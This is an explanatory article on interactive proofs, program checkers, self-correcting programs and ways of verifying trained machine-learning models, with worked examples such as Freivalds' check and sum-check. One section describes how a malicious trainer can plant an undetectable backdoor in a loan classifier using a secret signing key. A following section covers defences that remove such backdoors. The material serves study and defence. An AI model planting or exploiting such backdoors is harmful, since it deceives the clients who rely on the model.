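# Self-Proving Models and Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning

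## What can be verified about a learned model

An interactive proof is a protocol in which a party with little time or data questions a stronger party it does not trust, then accepts or rejects that party's claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the theory of computation in 1985. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) applied it to machine learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asking whether the buyer of a trained model can check its quality with less data than training it would require. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) proposed self-proving models, which learn to prove to a fixed checking algorithm that each of their answers is correct.

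Most people who use a large model are in the weak party's position. They cannot repeat the training, and often they cannot solve the problem they asked the model about. Whether they can still check anything depends a good deal on what they want to check.

### A prover, a verifier and a factorization

At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole silently worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 on the blackboard, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 by hand and got the same number. He later said that finding those two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". His audience could check them in less than an hour, without having to trust Cole or know how he had found them.

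Cole is the *prover* here: the powerful, untrusted party that makes a claim and tries to have it accepted. The audience is the *verifier*, the trusted party with limited time or data that decides whether to accept. The definition in Amit and colleagues starts from a function F* that gives the correct output for every input x, and asks two things of a verifier V:

- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover P* that gets every correct output accepted. For all x, Pr[V accepts (x, F*(x)) after questioning P*] = 1. (Other definitions settle for a probability close to 1.)
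- *Soundness*: no prover gets an incorrect output accepted, except with small probability. For every prover P and every x and y with y ≠ F*(x), Pr[V accepts (x, y) after questioning P] ≤ s.

The number s is the *soundness error*. "Every prover" includes one with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code.

A verifier that multiplies the two factors in full has a soundness error of zero. A faster verifier can choose a three-digit prime at random and compare remainders. If it chooses 101, Cole's factors leave remainders of 23 and 45, whose product, 1,035, leaves 25, as does 2⁶⁷ − 1. True factors pass this test whatever the prime, so completeness still holds, but false factors sometimes pass too. If the verifier allows factors of at most nine and twelve digits, a false product differs from 2⁶⁷ − 1 by less than 10²¹, and a nonzero number of that size has at most ten different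 three-digit prime divisors. Since there are 143 three-digit primes, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 10/143, or about 7%. Repeating the test five times, with a new random prime each time, brings that below two in a million.

The prover must give the factors before the prime is chosen at random, because a prover who knew the prime beforehand could choose false factors with matching remainders. In *Self-Proving LLMs*, lecture notes from a course at MIT, Gozon and Tian (2026) make the general point that interaction would add nothing if the verifier used no randomness, since the prover could work out every question in advance and send all the answers at once.

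Verification is useful only if checking an answer takes fewer resources than finding one. Amit and colleagues observe that a verifier with the honest prover's resources could run the honest prover's computation itself and ignore everyone else. Their definition requires the verifier to run in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), but they would accept limits on other resources, such as memory, as long as the verifier needs less than the honest prover.

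In practice, factoring a large number takes far more computing than checking the factors. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a security engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a challenge number of 270 digits. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* (2026), the run took ten days, up to 2,048 graphics processors and about 30 processor-years. Checking the result takes one multiplication, which a phone does in a fraction of a second. However, nobody has proved that factoring must be this hard. Rumours spread in November 2026 that an AI laboratory had found a fast method, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) found no published evidence for them. A fast method would make the prover less necessary, but the check would be as sound as before.

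### Learning from examples

In Cole's case, both parties have the whole problem, but a claim about a learned model is usually about data that neither party has in full. Stating such a claim precisely requires some terms from learning theory. The standard framework is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.

The data are pairs (x, y) drawn from an unknown *distribution* D. For example, x might be a patient's test results, and the label y might be 1 if the patient has a certain disease and 0 if not. A *hypothesis* h is a rule that predicts the label from x, and its loss L(h) is the probability that it predicts the wrong label for a fresh pair from D. The learner looks for a hypothesis with low loss in a *hypothesis class* H, such as all decision trees of a certain size or all settings of the weights in one neural network. L(H) denotes the lowest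 loss achievable within H.

In the *realisable* case some rule in the class predicts every label correctly, so L(H) is zero. Real data seldom oblige. *Agnostic* PAC learning drops the assumption: whatever the distribution, and for any ε and δ that the user names, the learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis h with

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

The δ accounts for "probably" and the ε for "approximately". The standard is relative to the best rule in the class. If that rule is wrong 30% of the time and ε is 1%, a learner meets the standard by returning a rule that is wrong 31% of the time, even if that rule is of little use to a patient.

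How many examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the *VC dimension* d, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis: the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Take rules on the number line that predict 0 below some cut-off and 1 above it. They can give a single point either label, but given two points they can never label the left one 1 and the right one 0, so d = 1. Rules that predict 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it can label two points in all four ways, but they fail on three points whose labels should read 1, 0, 1, so here d = 2. The theorem that Goldwasser and colleagues build on puts the number of examples for agnostic learning at the order of

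(d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

A class with a hundred times the VC dimension needs roughly a hundred times the data, and halving the permitted excess error quadruples the data required. Raising the confidence level adds comparatively little, because the amount of data depends on δ only through a logarithm.

The kind of access matters as well as the amount. A *random example* is an input drawn from D, together with its label. With a *membership query*, the learner chooses an input and asks for its label. Being able to choose can make a large difference. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) discusses AC⁰[2], a class of functions that shallow circuits with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates can compute. Earlier researchers found a learner for this class that uses membership queries and runs in quasi-polynomial time (slower than polynomial, far faster than exponential).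 Whether a learner can do the same with random examples alone has been an open question for years, even in the realisable case with uniformly distributed inputs.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Verifying a model" can refer to any of four claims, and proving one usually doesn't prove the others.

| Claim | What a user learns | What the verifier lacks |
|---|---|---|
| This output is correct on this input | Whether to rely on this one answer | Time to work out the answer |
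| This hypothesis is nearly the best in its class | Whether a better learner could have got much more from the same class | Labelled examples, or the right to choose them |
| This data distribution has this property | Whether the data are as the supplier describes them | Samples |
| This output really came from this model on this input | Whether the provider ran the model it promised | Time to run the model, and often the model's weights |

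Cole's claim was about one output, as is a chatbot's claim that the answer to an algebra question is 42. A proof of such a claim fully establishes that the answer is correct, but gives the user no information about the next answer. It also requires "correct" to have an exact meaning. Gozon and Tian mention questions such as what to say to one's professor, for which somebody would first have to translate loose language into a formal statement.

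The claim that a hypothesis is nearly the best in its class matters most to someone who is paying for a model. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, a set of MIT lecture slides, imagines a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model with 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can easily check the accuracy. By a standard inequality for averages, about 18,400 fresh labelled examples are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however complex the model is. But testing this one model won't show whether 80% is about the best the class can do or whether the seller did a sloppy job on a problem where 95% was within reach. That depends on L(H), the loss of the best rule in the class, which the buyer doesn't know. In the realisable case, L(H) is zero by assumption, so a good test score is enough evidence. In the agnostic case, the buyer can seek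 the seller's help through a protocol called *PAC verification*, after which the buyer either has a hypothesis within ε of the best or has rejected.

A claim about the data distribution need not involve a model. A supplier of medical records might claim that they cover at least 50,000 distinct diagnoses, or that their entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over its possible values) is above some figure. Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur studied interactive proofs for claims of this type in 2018. Such a proof tells the user about the data, but a poor learner can still produce a poor model from it. A claim about the distribution can also help in judging a model. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, "No rule in this class has a loss below 15%" is a statement about the distribution, and it is the information that the buyer of the million-dollar model lacks.

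The last claim in the table concerns whether the provider ran the model it promised. A company that sells access to a large model could save money by running a smaller one, or its servers could have a bug. Cryptographic proofs can rule this out, though many of them are *arguments*, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Such a proof assures the user that the output is what the promised model computes, whether or not that output is correct. If an image classifier is 79% accurate, the provider can prove just as convincingly that it ran the classifier on the 21% of images it mislabels. Conversely, a provider can break its promise by substituting a smaller model and still return a correct answer, such as 56 for 7 × 8.

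A proof that training was executed correctly also doesn't show that the resulting model is good. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a client who pays a company to train a model and demands a proof that the company executed the agreed algorithm. The company could have used skewed data and still produced a valid proof. Even with good data and correct execution, a neural network can get stuck at a poor solution. A verifier that checks quality should reject that network, even though every step of the computation was correct.

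The third column of the table combines two cases that differ in what kind of protocol can help. When the claim is about one output or one run, the verifier could in principle check it alone, given enough computing time and, for a run, the model's weights. When the claim is about a distribution, or about a hypothesis measured against one, more computing cannot make up for missing data, because the verifier's only information about the distribution comes from the examples it receives. Gur and colleagues distinguish two limits on a verifier of learning. It may have the same kind of access to data as the prover but use far fewer examples or queries, or it may receive only random examples while the prover can make membership queries.

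### Why average accuracy does not settle a single case

A model that is right 99% of the time gives 10,000 wrong answers in a million, and its accuracy score can't be used to identify them. Amit and colleagues describe a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, so he has reason to think the answer is probably right, but he would have the same reason if it were wrong. Asking the model to explain itself may not help, since it can argue persuasively for a false answer. Gozon and Tian give the medical example of a patient who is told that one person in a hundred dies in an operation and mostly wants to know whether they will be that person.

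The average also depends on the distribution of inputs. A model's score on school algebra is weak evidence of how it will do on other kinds of questions, and even weaker evidence for questions chosen because the model fails on them. Soundness does not depend on the distribution, because by definition it must hold for every input.

Suppose the user of the 99% model has a verifier with a soundness error of one in a thousand. The verifier then accepts at most ten of the 10,000 wrong answers on average. Soundness limits how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer, but the user wants to know how often an accepted answer is wrong, which also depends on how many of its right answers the model can prove. If it can prove all 990,000, about one accepted answer in 99,000 is wrong. If it can prove only 990, ten of every thousand accepted answers may be wrong, the same 1% as before. Repeating the check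 with fresh randomness reduces the soundness error and can make this percentage very small, but in the second case the user still has no proof for 989,010 correct answers.

Completeness guarantees that some honest prover could get every correct answer accepted, but a trained model may not be that prover. Gozon and Tian point out that training a model to be accurate does not automatically train it to produce proofs. Amit and colleagues therefore measure a model by its *verifiability*, the probability that, on an input drawn from a given distribution, the verifier accepts the model's answer after questioning the model about it.

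## 1977 to 1993: Programs that check, test and correct themselves

Computer scientists wanted to verify ordinary software long before anyone wanted to verify a learned model. A programmer is more likely to be careless than dishonest, but the user has much the same problem, because the program returns an answer that would take too much work to compute again. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a fast way to check one very common computation, the product of two matrices.

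### Freivalds' check

A program receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is a billion when n is 1,000. Faster methods exist, but nobody knows one whose running time grows only as n².

Freivalds' check runs in that time. The verifier sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. It computes Br, then A(Br), then Cr, and checks whether the last two are equal. Each matrix-vector product takes n² multiplications, so one trial with n = 1,000 takes about three million.

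If C is right, the two sides always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The check misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the i-th. Suppose the verifier tosses the coin for r's j-th entry last. The other terms in row i already add up to some fixed number s, so the i-th entry of Dr is s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. At most one of these is zero because d is nonzero, so a trial misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

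A single trial misses some errors half the time. Multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives a bottom row of (43, 50). If the program returns (43, 51), the two sides differ only when the second entry of r is 1. The trials are independent, so the probability that 20 of them all miss an error is at most 1/2²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For n = 1,000, 20 trials take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the billion that the schoolbook method needs.

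### Program checkers

Freivalds' check uses a fact about matrices. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, asked what a check of this sort should look like for any function f. Their answer, the *program checker*, is an algorithm that receives an input x and a program P that is supposed to compute f. It may run P on any inputs it likes but uses it as a black box, without reading its code. It has to meet two conditions:

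- If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs "correct" with high probability.
- If P(x) ≠ f(x), the checker outputs "incorrect" with high probability.

When P is right on x and wrong somewhere else, the checker may output either verdict. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, describe checking as an application of interactive proofs in which the program acts as the prover. Unlike P, which is a fixed program, a prover can adapt its answers to earlier messages.

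This definition alone would let a checker ignore P and compute f(x) with a second program, which might well have the same bug. Blum and Kannan therefore also require the checker's running time, not counting the time P takes to answer, to grow more slowly than that of any known program for f.

One of their checkers is for *graph isomorphism*. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and two graphs G and H are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. With 100 points, there are about 10¹⁵⁸ renamings. The checker first runs P on G and H to get P's answer on whether they are isomorphic.

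If P outputs yes, the checker uses P to find the renaming, by the method outlined in the encyclopedia article *Graph isomorphism problem*. It marks one point of G with a small distinctive change, marks a point of H in the same way, and runs P to test whether the marked graphs are isomorphic. If P outputs no, the checker tries another point of H. Once it finds a match, it moves on to the next point of G. For 100 points, this takes at most 5,050 runs of P. The checker ends with either a complete renaming, which it can verify line by line, or proof that P's outputs contradict each other.

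If P returns no, the checker has no renaming to verify, so it tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of the chosen graph's points, and runs P to test whether the result is isomorphic to G. If the original answer was right, a correct program will return yes exactly when the coin chose G. If it was wrong and the graphs are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of G looks the same as a shuffled copy of H, so P can match the coin only by luck. If the checker repeats the test 20 times, the chance that P matches the coin every time is below one in a million.

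The checker's own work takes polynomial time. László Babai's 2015 algorithm, the fastest known for general graph isomorphism, takes quasi-polynomial time, so the checker still meets the requirement that it be faster.

### Testing a program against itself, then correcting it

A user who learns that a program's output is incorrect still lacks the correct one. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that, for some functions, a user can get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, presents their method as two algorithms. A *self-tester* establishes that the program is right on most inputs, and a *self-corrector* then uses the program to compute the function on any input the user chooses. The user can make either algorithm's chance of failure as small as desired.

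The simplest case is a linear function, meaning one for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Multiplying by 7 modulo 1,000 is an example. To test a program P for it, one chooses x and y at random and checks whether

P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y).

This *linearity test* doesn't require knowing any correct value of f. A correct program always passes. Conversely, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that if P fails with a probability δ below 2/9, some linear function agrees with P on all but at most a fraction 2δ of the inputs. A program that differs from every linear function on more than 10% of inputs therefore fails each trial with a probability above 5%, and passes 100 independent trials with a probability below 0.6%.

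The condition on δ matters. For example, a program could work modulo a large power of three and round every number to the nearest multiple of three. It would break the identity only when x and y both round up or both round down, which happens in two trials out of nine, but no linear function would agree with it on more than a third of the inputs.

Passing the test also doesn't show that P is close to the *right* linear function. A program that multiplies by 8 instead of 7 passes every time. To rule this out, the tester can compute P's corrected value at 1, by the method below, and check that it equals f(1) = 7. This one value is enough because it determines the whole linear function.

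Now suppose that P is wrong on 10% of inputs and a user wants f(x) for one particular x. P may well be wrong on that very x, and running it again would only produce the same wrong answer. The corrector instead picks a random r and computes

P(x + r) − P(r).

If both values are right, their difference is f(x). Since r is uniformly random, so is x + r, because adding a fixed x shifts every possible r by the same amount. So each of the two values is wrong with probability 10%. The two inputs depend on each other, but the chance that at least one value is wrong is still at most the sum, 20%. Each trial is therefore right at least 80% of the time.

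The corrector runs 25 trials with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, which can be wrong only if at most 12 trials are right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent trials, the probability that the share of correct answers in k trials falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2kt²). Here k is 25 and t is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which gives exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%. This bound is loose, since the majority is wrong only about once in 2,700 cases if each trial is right exactly 80% of the time. With 100 trials, the bound drops below two in a hundred million.

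This guarantee holds for every single x, although it is derived from an average like the one an accuracy score provides. It requires running the program 50 times instead of once. A self-tester and a self-corrector can also be combined into a checker, which tests P, computes the corrected value at x, and compares it with P(x).

### Correcting the permanent

Richard Lipton extended self-correction from linear functions to polynomials. His best-known example is the *permanent* of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. The determinant is easy to compute, but every known exact method for computing the permanent takes exponential time.

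The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in the matrix's entries. To compute the permanent of a matrix X, Lipton's corrector picks a random matrix R. The permanent of X + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so n + 1 values determine it. The corrector runs the program on X + tR for t = 1, 2, ..., n + 1 and interpolates to t = 0, which gives the permanent of X. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than n + 1, each queried matrix is uniformly random.

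For 2 × 2 matrices, interpolation gives

perm(X) = 3 perm(X + R) − 3 perm(X + 2R) + perm(X + 3R).

For example, the matrix X with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has permanent 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. If the randomly drawn R has rows (5, 1) and (2, 7), the three permanents on the right-hand side are 81, 24 and 41 modulo 101. The right-hand side is then 3 × 81 − 3 × 24 + 41 = 212, which is 10 modulo 101.

All n + 1 answers have to be right in the same trial, so the program has to be more accurate as n grows. If it errs on at most one matrix in 3(n + 1), each trial is right at least two thirds of the time, and a majority vote over enough trials is almost certainly right. For 20 × 20 matrices, that means at most one error in 63. The method also shows that the permanent cannot be much easier to compute in the average case than in the worst case. If someone found a fast program that was right on 99% of 20 ×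 20 matrices, the corrector would turn it into a fast program that is almost certainly right on each of them.

*Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions* (Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues, 1991) extended both testing and correcting to polynomials in general and to functions that programs compute only approximately.

### Which functions allow it

All of these correctors rely on *random self-reducibility*: one can work out f(x) from the values of f at other inputs, each of them random. Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, define it through query functions q₁, ..., q_k and a recovery function p such that, for every x and every random choice r,

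f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), ..., f(u_k)), where uᵢ = qᵢ(x, r).

Each query uᵢ must be uniformly random on its own, though the queries may depend on one another. For a linear function, the queries are x + r and r, and the recovery function subtracts the second answer from the first.

Because the queries are uniformly random, the position of the errors does not matter. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a 10% chance of being wrong on each query, wherever those errors are. If the queries fell more often in some region, and the errors were concentrated there, that chance would be higher.

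Many functions have no such structure. Suppose f is 1 on a single secret password and 0 on everything else. A program that always returns 0 is wrong only on the password, which random queries will almost never hit, so a corrector cannot fix the program unless the password is built into it. Correction also fails for a function whose values are independent coin tosses, because its values on other inputs contain no information about f(x). NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, probably lack self-reductions of at least one kind. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed in 1993 that a self-reduction for one of these problems, with all its queries chosen in advance, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that most theorists believe to be infinite.

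### Backdoors that nobody can find

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld designed their corrector for bugs, but it works just as well on errors planted deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) made this relevant to machine learning. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on its own data and finds it accurate, but the company has kept a secret key. The key lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

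The paper proves two main results, both under cryptographic assumptions. First, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. This relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce. The second result covers only two simple kinds of network built on random features, but even someone who inspects all the weights and training data has no efficient way to tell the backdoored model from an honest one. For these networks, the trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

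Because of that last detail, a proof that training was executed correctly would not be enough to protect a client. The proof would also have to show that the random numbers were generated honestly, or the client would have to supply them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also considered other defences, and showed that backdoors based on signatures can remain after further training by the client. Adding noise to each input helps only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

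### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An accurate classifier with a backdoor is a program that is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that an attacker chose. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-correction could repair such a classifier without anyone finding the backdoor. They compared this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs.

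The queries need more careful design when an attacker can choose which inputs the program gets wrong. The paper illustrates self-correction with a program for addition modulo n that is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the corrector picks a random u and has the program add x + u and y − u. The example has to assume that the errors fall at random, because the pair (x + u, y − u) always has the same sum as (x, y). An attacker could corrupt every pair with that sum, which is only 1/n of all inputs, and the final addition would be wrong for every u.

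The paper's constructions assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate, which the user can test on fresh examples. They also require the user to know how the inputs are distributed, and the true labels to be close to a function with a particular structure. They guarantee a label that is the same, up to a stated tolerance, whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor, but they don't guarantee the true label for every input.

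One construction produces an entirely new classifier. The classifier's inputs are n uniformly random values of +1 or −1, and any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of *parities*, which are products of some of the inputs. The construction applies when every nonzero weight in the function behind the labels has size at least τ. If the supplied model is close enough to that function, its large weights are on the same parities, whatever the attacker did. The user finds those parities by querying the model with an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, then estimates their weights afresh from clean labelled examples. The attacker has no influence over the result, except with negligible probability.

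For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, this takes polynomial time, while the best known method for learning such a tree from random examples takes quasi-polynomial time. However, the proof for yes-or-no labels requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For trees of depth three, τ is 1/4, so the supplied model can be wrong on at most one input in 2,304. For trees of depth seven over 128 inputs, the limit is about one in 590,000. The best tree must meet the same limit, which rules out data with ordinary amounts of noise.

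Another construction corrects one prediction at a time when the labels are close to a linear function of n real-valued features. The formula P(x + r) − P(r) fails here because, if the inputs fill a bounded region, x + r may lie outside it, where nothing is guaranteed about the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two points on a straight line with x, each uniformly random in the region when taken alone. They extend the line through the model's two predictions to x, repeat this with new points, and take the median. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the method needs no labelled examples, while fitting a linear function from scratch needs at least on the order of n labelled examples.

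The model has to be more precise than the prediction it is used to guarantee, because extrapolating from the two points magnifies small errors. To guarantee a prediction within δ, the model has to be within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 features, guaranteeing a house price to within $2,000 requires a model that is usually correct to within $1. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version that uses some labelled examples reduces the error growth from order n to order n^0.9, but this is not much of an improvement at 100 features. For polynomials of degree d, the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)^d.

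Some assumptions about the data seem necessary. The paper shows that if labels have no structure, querying the model helps the user no more than a similar number of fresh labelled examples would, so the user might as well train a new model. In the same year, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a different game, in which the attacker chooses the true function and the input to classify is random. They too found that defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

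### Searching for self-reductions

A corrector needs an identity that f satisfies, and for some forty years experts had to derive these identities by hand. At the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Erata and colleagues presented Bitween, a system that automates the search. Bitween evaluates a function at random x and r and at combinations such as x + r, x − r and xr. It multiplies these values together, usually no more than two or three at a time, and uses regression to look for a short formula that links the products. It then rounds the coefficients to simple fractions and tries to prove the formula with computer algebra.

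From 15 random samples, Bitween found what the authors believe is the first known self-reduction for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function common in neural networks:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

With x = r = 1, σ(2) ≈ 0.8808 and σ(1) ≈ 0.7311, and the right-hand side also comes to 0.7311. The formula is the rule eˣ = eˣ⁺ʳ/eʳ rewritten in terms of σ, because σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) = eˣ.

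On a benchmark of 80 mathematical functions, the regression method found self-reductions for 43. In a second version, a language model proposes new combinations to try and can use the regression and the algebra as tools. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, this version found self-reductions for 64 of the functions. The result is inconclusive for the other 16, because a search limited to short formulas can miss a self-reduction that exists. The model returned 1,654 identities with the tools, of which 26 failed the automatic proof, and 711 without either tool, of which 172 failed.

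An identity alone is also not enough to build a corrector. Bitween's experiments drew inputs from the range −10 to 10, and x + r can fall outside that range, the same problem that made P(x + r) − P(r) fail for linear regression. The benchmark also consists of functions that mathematicians can already define exactly, such as logarithms and activation functions. The bank would need an identity for the rule that separates good loans from bad ones, and nobody can write that rule down.

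## 1985 to 2016: Interactive proofs and provers that can run in practice

When a program claims that two graphs are isomorphic, Blum and Kannan's checker can extract a renaming of the vertices from the program and verify it. When the program answers "no", the checker uses a coin-tossing test, because nobody knows a short written proof, for graphs in general, that every possible renaming fails. The test goes back to an interactive proof by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson. *Lecture Notes 22*, a course handout on the history of the subject, dates that proof to 1987.

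### Telling two graphs apart

Let G₀ be a ring of six points and G₁ a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and every point lies on exactly two lines. The prover claims that the two graphs are not isomorphic. One round of the protocol goes like this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, shuffles the names of the chosen graph's points, and sends the result, H, to the prover.
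2. The prover answers which of the two graphs H came from.
3. The verifier rejects if the answer differs from the coin.

Here the honest prover only has to check whether H is connected. In general, if the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the graphs, so a prover with enough computing power can always identify which one.

Now suppose the claim is false because G₁ is also a ring of six points, with the names in a different order. Six named points can form 60 different rings, and the shuffle produces each with probability 1/60, whichever ring the verifier started from. H therefore contains no information about the coin, and any prover's answer matches it with probability exactly 1/2. The same holds for any two isomorphic graphs. The verifier uses a fresh coin and shuffle each round, so earlier rounds don't help the prover, and a false claim passes all k rounds with probability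 1/2ᵏ.

All of this depends on the coin being private, because a prover who saw it could repeat it. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to convert any interactive proof into a *public-coin* one, in which the verifier's messages are its random choices. However, the conversion can make an efficient honest prover inefficient, as Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*.

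### The sum-check protocol

Theorists generally believed that interactive proofs could handle little more than ordinary written proofs, according to *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan overturned that belief in December 1989 with an algebraic method. Its best-known form is the *sum-check protocol*, which proves the value of a polynomial's sum over all points whose coordinates are 0 or 1.

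Take g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 2x₁x₂ + x₃, with all arithmetic modulo 97. The prover claims that the values of g at the eight 0/1 points add up to 8. Each of these values is between 0 and 3, so the true sum is between 0 and 24, and no two different sums in that range are equal modulo 97.

In round 1, the prover leaves the first variable open and adds up g over the other two. It sends the result, a polynomial in one variable, g₁(z) = 4z + 2. The values of g₁ at 0 and 1 should add up to the claimed sum, and they do, since 2 + 6 = 8. The verifier then draws a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that g adds up to g₁(10) = 42 when x₁ = 10 and the other two variables range over 0 and 1.

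In round 2, the prover sends g₂(z) = 40z + 1, the sum of g(10, z, x₃) over x₃ = 0 and 1. The verifier checks that 1 + 41 = 42 and draws 5. Since g₂(5) = 201, which is 7 modulo 97, the claim is now that g(10, 5, 0) + g(10, 5, 1) = 7.

In round 3, the prover sends g₃(z) = g(10, 5, z), which is z + 3 modulo 97. The verifier checks that 3 + 4 = 7 and draws 20, which gives g₃(20) = 23. No variables are left to sum over, so the verifier computes g(10, 5, 20) = 120 itself. This is also 23 modulo 97, so the verifier accepts.

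Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 9. If it sends the true g₁, the verifier rejects at once, because 2 + 6 isn't 9. The prover therefore has to send a false polynomial, and then another in each later round to stay consistent with the first. With the same random numbers, this might go as follows:

| Round | True polynomial | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's check | True value at the random number | Prover's value |
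|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4z + 2 | 5z + 2 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 42 | 52 |
| 2 | 40z + 1 | 50z + 1 | 1 + 51 = 52 | 7 | 57 |
| 3 | z + 3 | 51z + 3 | 3 + 54 = 57 | 23 | 53 |

The prover passes all three checks, but the verifier computes g(10, 5, 20) = 23 instead of 53 and rejects.

The lie would have succeeded if the verifier had drawn 0 in round 1, because 5z + 2 and 4z + 2 both equal 2 at z = 0. The false claim would have become true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one of the 97 possible values, so a false claim becomes true with probability at most 1/97 in each round. Over three rounds, the soundness error is at most 3/97, or about 3.1%.

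For a polynomial in m variables with degree at most d in each, the same argument bounds the error by md/p when the arithmetic is modulo a prime p. Choosing a larger prime makes this bound as small as needed. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound for g is about one in a billion billion.

With three variables, the verifier might as well have added up the eight values. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ values, but the verifier only has to check 50 short polynomials and evaluate the original one once. The coins are public, unlike in the graph protocol, but the prover has to send each polynomial before it sees the next random number.

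### From permanents to everything in PSPACE

Lund and his co-authors first used their method on the permanent. They say it was inspired by the work of Blum, Luby, Rubinfeld and Lipton on self-testing and self-correcting. Like Lipton's corrector, their protocol evaluates permanents along a line of matrices.

The prover claims a value for the permanent of an N × N matrix of zeros and ones. Expanding the permanent along the first row gives N smaller matrices, and the prover states a permanent for each. The verifier merges these claims two at a time. For matrices C and D of size r, the permanent of C + x(D − C) is a polynomial in x of degree at most r, equal to the permanent of C at x = 0 and of D at x = 1. The prover sends this polynomial, and the verifier checks those two values against the earlier claims. The verifier then picks a random x, which leaves a single claim about the permanent of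 the matrix at that x. If either earlier claim was false, the new one is almost certainly false too. Repeating these steps eventually leaves a 1 × 1 matrix, whose permanent the verifier can read off.

For an N × N matrix, the probability of error is below N³/p, where p is a prime larger than N!. For a 20 × 20 matrix, this is less than one in a hundred trillion. The honest prover only computes permanents, so Lund and colleagues could replace it with an untrusted program for the permanent and obtain a program checker.

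Translating logic into arithmetic extends the method to other problems. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The formula "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₃" becomes (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃). Summing this expression over all eight ways to set the variables to 0 or 1 gives 3, the number of settings that make the formula true. Sum-check can therefore prove how many solutions a formula has. In particular, it can prove that a formula has no solutions, for which no short written proof is known in general.

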